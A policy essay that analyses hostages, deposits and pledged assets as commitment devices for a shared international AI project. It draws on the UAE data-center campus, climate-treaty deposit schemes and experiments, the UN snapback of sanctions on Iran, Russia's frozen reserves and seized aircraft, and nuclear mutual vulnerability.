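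Nobody had broken the US-Emirati deal. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war, so it falls far short of the neutral location that the compute escrow proposal calls for.

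A hostage is a weaker commitment if an outsider might destroy it, even before any attack. In the three-state example, a hostage that A is sure to lose after a breach must be worth more than 160. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that an outsider will destroy the hostage whatever A does. A then has only a three-in-four chance of saving the hostage by keeping its word, so the hostage must be worth more than 160 ÷ 0.75, or about 213. If the outsider does destroy it, A has no hostage to lose until it posts another.

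Such an attack can also upset the balance between partners. If Iran destroyed the American chips in Abu Dhabi, American companies would have less to lose from a break with the UAE, while Emirati investments in the US would be untouched. The American side could then more easily demand concessions from the UAE. Partners could agree in advance that whoever provided the destroyed hostage must rebuild it or supply a substitute, though a partner already tempted to leave might delay.

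A data center that serves as a hostage may even attract this kind of attack, because an enemy of both allies can hurt them both at once by striking it. The more the allies put into one site, the better a target it becomes.

In this case, the partners drew closer. When the Commerce Department relaxed its export rules in July, it cited the UAE's support during the war with Iran. A common enemy gave both governments a reason to cooperate that was unrelated to mutual hostages. The damaged AWS sites also weren't part of the new campus, so the episode doesn't show how the two governments would behave if one of them lost most of its stake.

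The UAE is now reconsidering the campus. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering underground halls and air defenses, and might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The first phase is likely to stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 says work is going as planned.

Dispersal makes it harder for an outsider to destroy everything at once, but each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Training a large model also works best when the chips are close together, so a scattered campus may be less useful for training. Spreading the sites within the UAE doesn't reduce the risk of seizure for the American companies, because the Emirati police could still reach every site.

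### What a host could do with foreign data centers

Brookings warns that building data centers abroad for the most advanced AI carries risks besides physical attack. Spies or insiders could steal model weights, sabotage equipment or gain secret access to the systems. Local law may let the host government demand data or make a company change how it operates, which can be a problem even in a close ally. The host could also use American dependence on its data centers to influence US decisions during a diplomatic dispute or a crisis.

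Stealing weights is a poor substitute for seizing a hostage, because a host can secretly copy the weights while the agreement is still working, whether or not the owner keeps its word. The risk of theft therefore makes hosting more dangerous for the owner without giving it much reason to keep the agreement.

Local legal powers come closer to making a data center a hostage, since they let the host government act without sending in troops. But the government could also use them as a pretext, ordering an inspection or demanding customer data in a dispute about something else. The company would then have to choose between obeying and losing access to its site.

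A data center works as a hostage because it gives the host country leverage. Brookings treats that leverage as a drawback for the US, which it is, but it could also reassure a partner that has reason to doubt American promises. The UAE has invested heavily in data centers that depend on chips from one country, the US, and might feel safer if the US would lose something important by cutting it off. Whether the US should accept that drawback depends on how much reassurance the UAE needs, and the UAE has so far gone ahead with much less than the full campus in place.

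The campus's value as a hostage also depends on the type of work it does. Brookings distinguishes training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' questions. Inference benefits from being near users, while companies can train a model almost anywhere. If Stargate UAE mainly serves customers in the region, losing it would cost American companies revenue but would not stop them from developing new models. A site that trained their best models would be a much stronger hostage, but also a much better target for spies.

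Brookings compares the long-term danger with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, but doubts that AI data centers will become as concentrated. Moving large training clusters back home would be slow and expensive, and the US might become committed to defending the countries that hosted them. The paper raises questions for later research and does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

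### Digital embassies

Governments can reduce some of these risks by giving foreign data centers special legal status. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes digital embassies, which are secure facilities in a host country where a guest country's data and computing remain under the guest's law.

Estonia pioneered the idea. After large cyberattacks in 2007, it wanted to keep copies of essential government records somewhere safe, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg. The treaty gives the Estonian premises protection similar to an embassy's. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain instead passed a domestic law that allows foreign law to apply in designated cloud facilities. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would cover computing as well as storage. In its strongest version, an entire data center would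 operate under the guest country's law.

Estonia wanted its records out of reach of both attackers and the host, whereas a hostage has to be within the holder's reach. A host that has promised never to enter the building can seize the machines only by breaking that promise. Doing so might damage its reputation and put its own facilities abroad at risk, so it is less likely to punish a breach. The Forum also recommends that guests be able to move their data and work elsewhere easily. This is sensible for a backup, but it makes a pledge less valuable, because a state that can leave quickly has less to lose from a seizure.

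Legal protection does help an honest giver, since it makes seizure on a pretext less likely. The table uses the earlier example in which A gains 160 by reneging. The first row keeps the earlier odds of seizure, and the other two use invented odds to show how legal status could change the size of the hostage that A's partners need.

| Legal status of A's data center | Chance of seizure if A reneges | Chance of seizure if A complies | Hostage must be worth more than |
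|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 90% | 30% | 267 |
| Full protection | 30% | 5% | 640 |
| Protection that ends after a proven breach | 90% | 5% | 188 |

Full protection makes A safer, but its partners then need a hostage more than twice as large. The last arrangement works better than the other two because it protects A only while A complies. A treaty could do this by stating that the building loses its protected status if an agreed panel finds a breach.

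A treaty would not stop a drone attack. Bahrain already had its law when Iran hit the AWS site there. Conditional protection also depends on the quality of the panel that decides when it ends. French courts took almost ten years to settle whether Iran's loan could stay frozen, and AI chips would be worth very little after that long.

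## Refundable deposits: climate treaty designs and laboratory tests

Unlike chips, a cash deposit doesn't go out of date during a long dispute. Economists have studied deposits mainly for climate treaties, where each country wants the others to cut emissions but would rather not pay for cuts itself. A stable climate is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it.

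Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose that each state pay a deposit to a neutral fund before anyone contributes. Once all have paid, a state gets its deposit back only if it contributes its full agreed share. In the published version, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009), the fund returns the deposit as soon as the state contributes.

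### Four states and a public good

Suppose four states each have 20 units to keep or contribute. Each unit contributed gives every state 0.4 units of benefit, so a state gives up 1 unit to produce 1.6 in total. Each state ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32 units if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if none contributes.

A state that withholds its 20 while the other three contribute gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, which is 12 more than it would get by contributing. All four states face the same incentive, so nobody contributes.

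Each state now pays a deposit of 13, assumed for the moment to come from separate money. The table shows what one state ends up with, not counting any deposit it gets back.

| Other states that contribute | It contributes | It withholds, no deposit | It withholds and loses a deposit of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 7 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 | 15 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 23 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 31 |

With the deposit, contributing is better whatever the others do. Gerber and Wichardt's general condition is that the deposit must exceed

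(a − b) × c,

where a is what it costs the state to contribute one unit, b is the benefit it gets back from that unit, and c is its agreed contribution. Here that is (1 − 0.4) × 20 = 12. This is the familiar condition h > G, for a hostage that the state is certain to lose. Contributing only part of the agreed amount doesn't help, because a state that gives 10 instead of 20 gains 6 and still loses its whole deposit.

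### When a state refuses to pay in

If even one state refuses to pay a deposit, the fund returns every deposit it has received. The states then play the original game, in which no state has a reason to contribute, and each ends up with 20.

This makes each state's payment decisive. If the other three have paid, the fourth ends up with 32 if it pays and 20 if it refuses. It can't refuse and still benefit from the others' contributions, because those would be refunded. If another state has already refused, paying costs nothing, since the money is returned.

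The scheme can still fail if states expect it to. If two states each expect the other to refuse, neither has a reason to pay, because neither can rescue the agreement alone. A small fee for running the fund makes this slightly worse. With a 5 percent fee, a state that paid in while others refused would lose 0.65. Gerber and Wichardt show that with a fee there are exactly two stable outcomes, in which either everyone pays or nobody does. But a state would be risking 0.65 to gain more than 11, so a little confidence in the others should be enough to persuade it to pay.

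A more serious problem is that every state has a veto. The other three stand to gain 36 between them, and a state that cares little about the outcome could demand much of that in return for signing. In Gerber and Wichardt's model, states can only accept or refuse a fixed deposit, which rules out this kind of bargaining.

The partners could instead let the agreement start with three members. Each member would then get 24, which is still better than 20, but the state left out would get 44. Every state would want to be the one left out, so they might never agree on which three should join.

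### What the experiments found

Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested deposits in the laboratory in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. Participants first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, then chose how much to contribute. If too few joined, they got their deposits back immediately and played the ordinary contribution game.

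With refundable deposits, groups came close to the best possible joint result when the agreement required everyone to join. If only some members had to join, deposits worked far less well and in some cases were disruptive, perhaps because members competed to be the one left out.

Other experiments also suggest that rules about who joins matter as much as rules about compliance. In an experiment by McEvoy (2008) and co-authors, members of a coalition could break their commitments and had to pay for their own enforcement. Total contributions fell, partly because a stable coalition now needed more members and partly because many members cheated. Contributions rose significantly once the rules required everyone to join. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* let participants free-ride either by staying out of an agreement or by joining it without complying. Enforcing compliance made a significant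 difference only when combined with enforcement against staying out.

Earlier experiments studied hostages between individuals. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated. Players could pledge a bond before choosing. A companion article, *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993), reports several experiments that support the ideas that people work out what each player will want to do at every later step, and that they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin.

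A cautious state might refuse to join the deposit scheme in the four-state example. Suppose all four states pay the deposit, but only this one contributes its 20 and the other three foolishly withhold theirs. It gets its deposit back but ends up with 8, when it could have been sure of 20 by refusing to join.

The fund could remove this risk by giving forfeited deposits to the states that contributed, a rule that is not part of Gerber and Wichardt's model. If one state withheld, each of the other three would receive about 4.3 and end up with about 28. A lone contributor would receive all three deposits, worth 39, and end up with 47. No state that contributed would finish below 20. The drawback, which Williamson identified, is that members who share the proceeds of a breach have a reason to find one.

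### From students to states

Laboratory participants are usually students playing for small sums, and people might behave differently if the stakes were high. *A Public Dilemma* examines a television show on which contestants played a Prisoner's Dilemma for large prizes. They cooperated 40 percent of the time, so small stakes cannot be the only reason people cooperate in experiments. But contestants who had earned more of the prize money cooperated less. A contestant's promise to cooperate was a good predictor of that contestant's choice but made no difference to how the opponent played, so even honest promises may do little to reassure a partner.

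A bigger difference between the laboratory and a treaty is that the experimenter holds the money, sees every contribution and applies the rules without error or fear. Experiments can show whether people understand a deposit and respond to it when forfeiture is certain, but not whether a government would believe that a fund would keep a great power's deposit. The results about joining are probably a better guide to treaties, because they depend less on the size of the prize than on who benefits from staying out.

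### Who holds the money

Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank as a possible holder of the deposits. They argue that a fund has an easier task than a court because it already has the money and only has to resist demands to give it back. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that enforcement between sovereign states has to deter cheating and be credible, meaning that someone will actually impose the penalty. He thinks a deposit meets both requirements. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, study an alternative, an independent enforcement body that the treaty's members fund. Such a body would still have to collect a penalty from a state that had already violated the treaty.

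Neutrality is hard to guarantee, however. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder, so other members might doubt that the Bank would make it forfeit its deposit. The government of the country where a deposit is held could also freeze the money for its own reasons, as Western governments did with Russia's reserves in 2022.

Members may also weaken the penalty. After a breach, they might want the offender back and offer to return its deposit if it rejoins. A state that expects this has less to lose by breaching. Fixed forfeiture rules would help, and *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) provides some indirect evidence for them. In that experiment, groups tried to reach a funding target under different rules for refunding contributions if they fell short. Automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly compared with no refunds, while optional refunds, chosen afterwards, did relatively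 poorly. These were refunds of contributions rather than deposits, so the comparison is loose.

### Judging a breach

Gerber and Wichardt would require a state that wants its deposit back to prove that it had contributed, whereas a court normally requires proof that someone broke the rules. The fund would need few inspectors of its own, which would keep it small and cheap to run.

Reversing the burden of proof works well for a promise to do something. State A could prove that it had delivered chips, paid its share or given its partners access to a model. It would struggle to prove that it had no secret AI program, because paperwork cannot rule out an undiscovered data center. For a promise not to do something, the members would need inspections and an agreed standard for how much doubt justifies withholding a deposit.

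Mistakes make a deposit more expensive and can make it useless. The next table uses the same four states and assumes that nobody receives a wrongly forfeited deposit. The deposit must be large enough that breaching increases a state's expected loss from forfeiture by more than the 12 it gains by withholding.

| Chance of forfeiture after a breach | Chance of forfeiture after compliance | Deposit must exceed | Average result for a state that complies |
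|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 12 | 32 |
| 90% | 10% | 15 | 30.5 |
| 90% | 30% | 20 | 26 |
| 60% | 40% | 60 | 8 |

In the last row, the judges can barely tell a breach from compliance. The deposit has to be 60, and an honest state can expect to lose 24 of it, so it would do better to stay out and keep its 20. With these figures, a state will join only if it is more than twice as likely to lose its deposit after a breach as after complying.

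Sharing forfeited money among the members would reduce their average loss from mistakes, since each would sometimes gain when another's deposit was forfeited by mistake. But it would also give members more reason to make false accusations. The fund could discourage this by requiring an accuser to put down a smaller deposit, which it would lose if the charge was baseless.

Cash has a clear advantage over a data center when judges get it wrong, because the fund can repay it with interest, while a wrecked data center is harder to restore. The fund could freeze a deposit as soon as a member makes an accusation and pay it out only after any appeal ends. A deadline would be essential, given that French courts took almost ten years over Iran's loan.

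### Sanctions that return without a vote

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how partners can stop one state from blocking a punishment. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in July 2015, reversed this for the sanctions lifted under the deal. They would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution to bring the sanctions back, and Russia and China could not use a veto to stop them.

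The US left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Most Council members rejected the claim, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The drafters had made the penalty automatic without settling whether a state that had left the deal could still trigger it.

Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim to be participants when they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes on 19 September, with nine against. A week later, Russia and China failed to win a six-month delay. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, about three weeks before the power to restore them was due to expire.

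Iran, Russia and China called the move legally void. Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits on enrichment, but it said it was responding to the American withdrawal and to Europe's failure to deliver the promised economic benefits. No independent panel had to decide whether this was a valid defense. The states that accused Iran could start the penalty, and Iran's supporters could stop it only by winning a vote that any of three Western governments could veto.

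The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran got around the veto, but governments still have to enforce the sanctions, and Russia and China said they would not. A deposit is less vulnerable to this problem because the fund already holds the money. A shared AI project could combine the two ideas by letting any member freeze another's deposit and giving an independent panel 30 days to release it. The accused member could not block its own penalty, and the accuser could not take the deposit just by making an accusation.

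### Rich and poor members

Deposits of different sizes can deter states equally well. Gerber and Wichardt let costs, benefits and contributions differ between states, and each state's deposit depends on what it would gain by withholding its contribution. In the example, a state that has promised 5 units gains 3 by keeping them, so a deposit just above 3 is enough.

A harder problem is that a state may not have enough money to contribute while its deposit is tied up. If the four states have only 20 units each and no other money, they can't contribute all 20 and also pay a deposit of more than 12. The most each can promise is about 12.5, backed by a deposit of about 7.5. Each would then end up with about 27.5 units instead of 32.

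Gerber and Wichardt propose working in stages. The fund could check contributions every month or year and return the deposits, which states could then use for the next stage. If the four states contributed one unit at a time, each would need to deposit only slightly more than 0.6 units per stage. A state with 20 units could contribute 19 this way, even before any benefits arrived.

In an AI project, a small, poor state that pays 2 percent of the costs could gain as much as a large one by copying the model weights, and it might be unable to afford a deposit large enough to deter it. A richer partner could lend it the money, but the loan would preserve the deterrent only if the small state still had to repay it after forfeiting the deposit. The partners could also reduce what the small state could steal by giving it less access to sensitive technology.

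Rich states pose a different problem because they can easily pay a deposit but may not care enough about losing it. A rich state that wants military dominance might break the agreement even if the deposit were large enough to bankrupt its partners.

### A deposit for the three-state project

Proposals for AI agreements have mostly relied on inspections and control over chips, and Patell and Guest's escrow uses hardware instead of cash. Gerber and Wichardt's deposit scheme suits an agreement to limit dangerous AI development, since a state that stayed out would still benefit from others' restraint, but it would have to be adapted for a shared AI project. Members of such a project can deny outsiders access to what they build, so they have less need to make everyone join. Their main worry is that the host will exploit them later.

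In the three-state example, A's deposit would have to exceed the 160 it gained from hold-up, twice the 80 that B and C together paid toward the project.

The partners could accept a smaller deposit if they put their own payments in escrow too. Suppose the fund keeps B's 40 until A provides access. If A then demands another 80, B can refuse, take back its 40 and restart its own program for a gain of 10, which leaves it with 50. Paying would leave it with 100 − 80 = 20. A could now extract at most just under 50 from each partner, so a deposit of 100 would be enough. However, A would have to find the money to build the data centers before its partners' payments arrived.

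The fund would also have to refund deposits later than in a climate agreement, where it can return a state's deposit as soon as that state has contributed. A has the strongest reason to cheat once the AI system is finished, so the fund would have to keep A's deposit until B and C no longer depended on A for access, which could take years. If A deposited $30 billion, the reported cost of the first phase of the campus in Abu Dhabi, and could otherwise have earned 4 percent on it, the wait would cost A $1.2 billion a year. The fund could avoid most of this cost by investing the money safely and paying A the income.

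Dividing the exchange into stages would help while the project was being built. B and C could pay each quarter, and A could open up the data centers and share its research at the same pace, so that nobody had much to gain by leaving at any point. But a deposit sized for an ordinary quarter would be far too small for the last stage if the finished system brought a sudden jump in power, and AI-driven growth could make even a large deposit seem trivial to A.

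## Russia's frozen reserves and the aircraft Russia kept

Economists have proposed climate treaties in which states pay deposits and know in advance what would make them forfeit the money. Russia's central bank had no such agreement with the countries where it kept about €300 billion in February 2022. Within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine that month, the European Union, the United States and others had frozen this money. Russia then kept hundreds of aircraft that foreign companies had leased to its airlines. Nobody had pledged the reserves or the aircraft as security, but each side began to use the assets it held as leverage against the other.

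### Where the money is

The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* (2026) puts the total of frozen Russian assets at about €300 billion, while Meduza (2026) gives €260 billion. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments around the world. Euroclear held €204 billion of these assets at the end of September 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026). About €13 billion of this belongs to private Russian investors rather than the central bank, according to a Bloomberg report in Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026).

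Until December 2025, the EU's freeze depended on sanctions that all 27 member states had to renew every six months, so a single veto could have sent the money back to Russia (Mayer Brown, 2025). The EU removed this danger on 12 December by adopting *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) by majority vote under an emergency clause. The regulation bans any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets until Russia stops the war, pays enough reparations to rebuild Ukraine without burdening the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy.

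The same month, EU leaders considered a "reparations loan" to Ukraine, funded by the cash that had built up at Euroclear. They could not agree on it and borrowed €90 billion on the capital markets instead. Ukraine has to repay the money only if it receives reparations. In a text that 25 leaders supported, the European Council (2025) reserved the right to use the Russian assets for repayment.

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed lending another €45 billion for 2027 on similar terms. A summit ended on 27 November without a deal, although 24 of the 27 members were in favor, according to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026). The budget guarantee behind the loan needed unanimity, though the loan did not. The leaders planned to try again in mid-December.

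### Freezing, using the income and confiscating

A freeze stops the owner from using an asset but does not change who owns it. When a bond that Russia holds through Euroclear matures, the issuer repays Euroclear, which cannot pass the cash on. Euroclear owes Russia that sum and meanwhile invests the cash. The EU says the cash does not belong to Russia's central bank, which has only a claim against Euroclear. This lets the EU take most of the interest without reducing what Euroclear owes.

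Euroclear earned €6.9 billion in interest on the frozen Russian assets in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025, when rates were lower, according to Interfax (2026). It earned €1.13 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026). Of that, it put €744 million toward the EU's support for Ukraine, paid €270 million in Belgian tax and kept €65 million for itself. Most of the rest covered costs. By October, Euroclear had paid the EU a total of €8 billion, about 4 percent of the Russian assets it held.

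Confiscating the reserves would end Russia's claim to them. The reparations loan would have left the claim in place, because Euroclear would still have owed Russia the money even as the EU spent the cash.

| Measure | What happens to Russia's claim | What the EU can spend | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | It survives, but Russia can't collect | Nothing | In force since 2022 |
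| Using the income | It survives | Most of the interest | Payments since 2024 |
| Reparations loan | It survives | The cash, lent to Ukraine | Proposed but not agreed |
| Confiscation | It ends | The assets themselves | Not adopted |

A freeze on its own has an α of 0, because the holder gains nothing it can use. It also costs the owner less than the full sum if the owner expects to get the money back. If Russia expected its €300 billion back after five years without interest, and could otherwise have earned 4 percent a year, the freeze would cost it about €53 billion in present value. Confiscation would raise h to the full €300 billion.

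### What Russia took

About 500 foreign-owned aircraft were in Russia when the war began, according to Treanor and Gibson's *English court leads the way in Russian aviation insurance dispute*. Western sanctions forced the leasing companies to end their contracts. In March 2022 Russia banned the export of the aircraft and let its airlines register them in Russia, so the companies could not get most of them back.

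The owners claimed on their insurance. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) summarizes six actions over 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion. At a similar average value, all 500 aircraft would be insured for roughly $15 billion, about a twentieth of the frozen reserves. The judge found that the owners had lost the aircraft because of the export ban, and held the insurers liable under war-risk policies. AerCap, the largest leasing company, was to recover about $1 billion.

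AerCap and other owners also reached settlements from 2023 onward, in which Russian insurers paid for some of the aircraft. These settlements did not rule out claims on the war-risk policies, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* (2025). The firm expected that a further trial might be held in 2026 over policies the airlines had taken out.

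Insurance protects an aircraft's owner but makes the aircraft less effective as a hostage, because the party that gave it has less reason to avoid a loss that an insurer will cover. Governments, not the leasing companies or their insurers, decided to impose sanctions, so they could leave others to pay for the losses.

The planes were useful to Russia, but less so than to their owners. Sanctions cut off official spare parts and maintenance, and Russian airlines risked losing the planes if they flew them to countries where a court might order their return. Their α was therefore below 1 and probably fell as they aged.

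Russia has also taken control of foreign companies' factories and shops. In September 2026 President Putin put the Russian businesses of Nestlé and Auchan under the temporary management of the company L.E.V. Management, according to Meduza's *Putin put Russian assets of French supermarket chain Auchan and Swiss food* (2026). His decree also covered the former Leroy Merlin chain. UNN's *Russia demands more than 18 trillion rubles from Europe for frozen assets* (2026) counts six Nestlé factories and more than 200 Auchan supermarkets. It also cites a Reuters report that the Russian units of the banks UniCredit and Raiffeisen could be next.

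Temporary management, like a freeze, leaves title with the foreign owner, though that may change. Russia took over the local business of the French food company Danone in 2023 and then arranged its resale, according to Journal du Net's *Vladimir Poutine place les actifs russes de Nestlé, Auchan et de l'ex-Leroy* (2026). In September 2025 Putin signed a decree to speed up the sale of seized assets.

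### Why the EU has not confiscated the reserves

International law generally protects a state's property from another state's courts, and it protects central bank reserves especially strongly. The exception that French courts made for Iran's Eurodif loan covers commercial disputes, so it does not extend to the war in Ukraine.

Governments froze the reserves without going through a court, and lawyers disagree about whether state immunity restrains governments as well as courts. One defense is that the freeze is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. A countermeasure should be as reversible as possible, so that the offending state has a reason to comply. A freeze fits this rule well, while confiscation is much harder to reverse.

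Supporters of using the money think the law allows it. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called spending Russian state assets on compensation for Ukraine "a lawful countermeasure", according to Kyiv Independent's *Amid EU push, Council of Europe launches rival bid to use Russian* (2026). The assembly is separate from the EU, and its view does not bind a court. Russia's central bank has challenged even the transfer ban, which is less drastic than spending the assets, before the EU's General Court, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

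European governments also worry that central banks elsewhere might decide their own reserves are unsafe and hold fewer euros, which would raise borrowing costs for European governments and companies. *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that Euroclear's managing director Edwin De Pauw made this argument to the European Parliament in November 2026. Euroclear holds €46 trillion for its clients, and if they withdrew half of one percent, that would exceed all the Russian money there.

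Euroclear has its own business to protect, so it is unlikely to play down the danger. The freeze has not driven its clients away, and the value of the assets it holds rose during 2026. But this is weak evidence of how clients would react to confiscation, which would be a much bigger step.

Belgium's main fear was that it would have to pay if Euroclear handed the cash to the EU for a loan to Ukraine and a court then ordered Euroclear to repay Russia. According to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026), the company had about €9.2 billion of core capital and €202 billion of assets related to Russian sanctions, so its capital would cover less than 5 percent of the claim. Belgium might have to rescue it, at a cost of up to about a third of the country's annual output. Bart De Wever, the Belgian prime minister at the time, led the opposition to the loan in December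 2025, and Euroclear still wanted enforceable guarantees from other member states a year later.

One proposal was to move the assets to another European custodian and promise to reimburse losses, including those from Russian retaliation. Its leading advocate, Hugo Dixon, said the EU could decide how to fund the promise if the need arose. That was not specific enough for Euroclear, which might have to pay at short notice.

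Russia has tried to make this danger real. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.17 trillion rubles (about €200 billion), and another court rejected Euroclear's appeal in July. EU courts will not enforce the judgment, but the central bank could try to seize Euroclear's property in countries such as China, the UAE or Kazakhstan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026).

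Reuters (2025) reported that Putin claimed the EU had dropped the plan because it would have faced serious repercussions. He had reason to present the outcome as a victory for Russian threats, but Belgium's concerns make the claim partly plausible. The property each side held may therefore have helped prevent confiscation, though it had not prevented the war or the freeze.

If so, Russia weakened its own position by taking over Nestlé's and Auchan's businesses while the EU was still holding back from confiscation. A company that has already lost its Russian business has less reason to lobby against it. Russia can still seize UniCredit's and Raiffeisen's local banks, but their owners may now doubt that European restraint will protect them.

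### Why the reserves did not prevent the invasion

Russia may have invaded despite having €300 billion in reserves to lose because it did not expect them to be frozen. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody forecasting Western sanctions had imagined a freeze. He was accusing the West of theft at the time, so he had a motive to make it sound unthinkable. Still, Russia left the money where Western governments could reach it. After the 2014 sanctions, it had moved much of its reserves out of dollars and into gold and yuan, but it kept a large share in euros. It may have expected the United States to act without the EU.

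If Russia saw only a one-in-five chance of a freeze that would cost it €53 billion, its expected loss was about €11 billion.

It is also possible that no realistic sum would have been enough. Putin may have valued control of Ukraine far more than the reserves, which would make G larger than h even if he was certain to lose them. Russia has kept fighting for more than four years with the money frozen.

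This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Russia would have to pay reparations as well as end the war to recover the money. The World Bank estimates the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $588 billion, almost three times the value of the Russian assets at Euroclear. A negotiated settlement might require much less, but on the EU's stated terms Russia could pay more to release its reserves than they are worth. The frozen money therefore gives Russia little reason to stop, and we can infer little from its refusal to stop about how much it would have given up in 2022 to avoid the loss.

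Russia also never pledged the reserves as a hostage. It kept money abroad to pay for imports and support the ruble. No agreement provided for Russia to lose that money if it attacked Ukraine. When Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders but posted no security for that promise. The EU put detailed conditions for releasing the reserves into a regulation only in December 2025, almost four years after the invasion.

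This last explanation fits the record best, partly because it helps to account for Russia's surprise. A government can more easily ignore a penalty that nobody has announced. But no public record shows how Putin weighed the reserves before the invasion, and an explicit pledge might also have failed to deter him if his aims were ambitious enough.

### What changes if the partners agree on forfeiture first

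Members of a shared AI project could avoid several of the EU's legal problems by writing the penalty into their treaty. Each state could waive immunity for the asset it pledges and list the acts that would cause it to lose that asset. Confiscating a special fund would also alarm other investors less than confiscating ordinary reserves, because the fund's rules would apply only to states that had agreed to them.

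The treaty should specify who pays if the offender retaliates against the holder. Belgium held most of Europe's Russian assets but wanted all EU members to share the risk. If B holds a data center that A has pledged to both B and C, C could agree in advance to cover half of B's losses. Otherwise B may decide that it would lose too much by punishing A, even though B and C together would gain from a credible threat.

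The voting rule also matters. Under the EU's old sanctions, a freeze ended unless every member state agreed to renew it, so one government friendly to Russia could have ended it. An AI project would do better to copy the snapback rule for UN sanctions on Iran, under which Iran's allies could not veto the return of sanctions.

Getting a pledge back must cost less than the pledge is worth. Suppose A has lost access to chips worth 200, and its partners demand 400 in compensation before returning them. A would rather abandon the chips. If the partners instead ask A to resume cooperation and pay 100, A has a reason to come back.

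As with the American chips in Abu Dhabi, the losses from Russia's seizures fell on companies rather than on the governments that made policy. If private companies own an AI project's chips, their government could promise to compensate them after a seizure, which would put more of its own money at stake.

Writing a penalty clause would not make a pledge large enough, and a state planning a breach would know exactly what to save for. Even with the clause, the partners might not carry out the full penalty. EU governments froze Russia's reserves within days but had still not confiscated them in November 2026. A treaty that only requires the holder to keep a deposit frozen is therefore easier to believe than one that requires it to seize and spend the money, although a freeze deters less if the offender expects it to end.

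## Mutual vulnerability: the ABM Treaty, Ukraine's disarmament and AI deterrence

The EU could freeze Russia's reserves because Russia had left the money in European accounts. A nuclear power can threaten something far more valuable without holding any of its rival's assets. Since the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have each been able to destroy the other's cities, and neither has been able to prevent it. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, and some strategists expect AI projects to create a similar one between states.

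### Cities as hostages

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) saw the nuclear standoff as an exchange of hostages. He pointed out that rulers once had to hand people over to a distrustful partner, whereas a missile can reach people at home from thousands of miles away. He thought hostages might be the only way to strike a bargain where nobody can sue for a broken promise. He also looked for other old devices that worked without trust, such as drinking wine from the same glass to show that it wasn't poisoned, or deliberately exchanging spies so that each side would get information it could believe.

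In the nuclear bargain, each government promises not to attack first, and h is nearly everything it has. The uncertain term is again the probability of forfeiture, because a country that has just lost its missiles in a surprise attack can't punish the attacker.

Schelling therefore cared less about how many weapons each side had than about which of them could survive an attack. A bomber on an open runway is useful mainly if its owner strikes first, which gives the enemy a reason to strike even earlier. A missile submarine that nobody can find does not have to be used early. Schelling wrote that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope the problem was insoluble, since a Soviet government that feared losing its missiles might launch them too soon.

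A threat of this kind also contains a promise, because it works only if a country that holds back can expect its rival to leave it alone.

The anthropologist Smail (2016), in *The Giving of Hostages*, objects that modern writers misuse the word "hostage". In the historical record people gave hostages voluntarily, as "emissaries of trust", and he suggests applying that older idea to relations between nuclear powers. He has a point about the Cold War, since neither government had offered its cities as hostages. But in 1972 the two governments agreed to leave most of their people undefended, which comes closer to giving a hostage.

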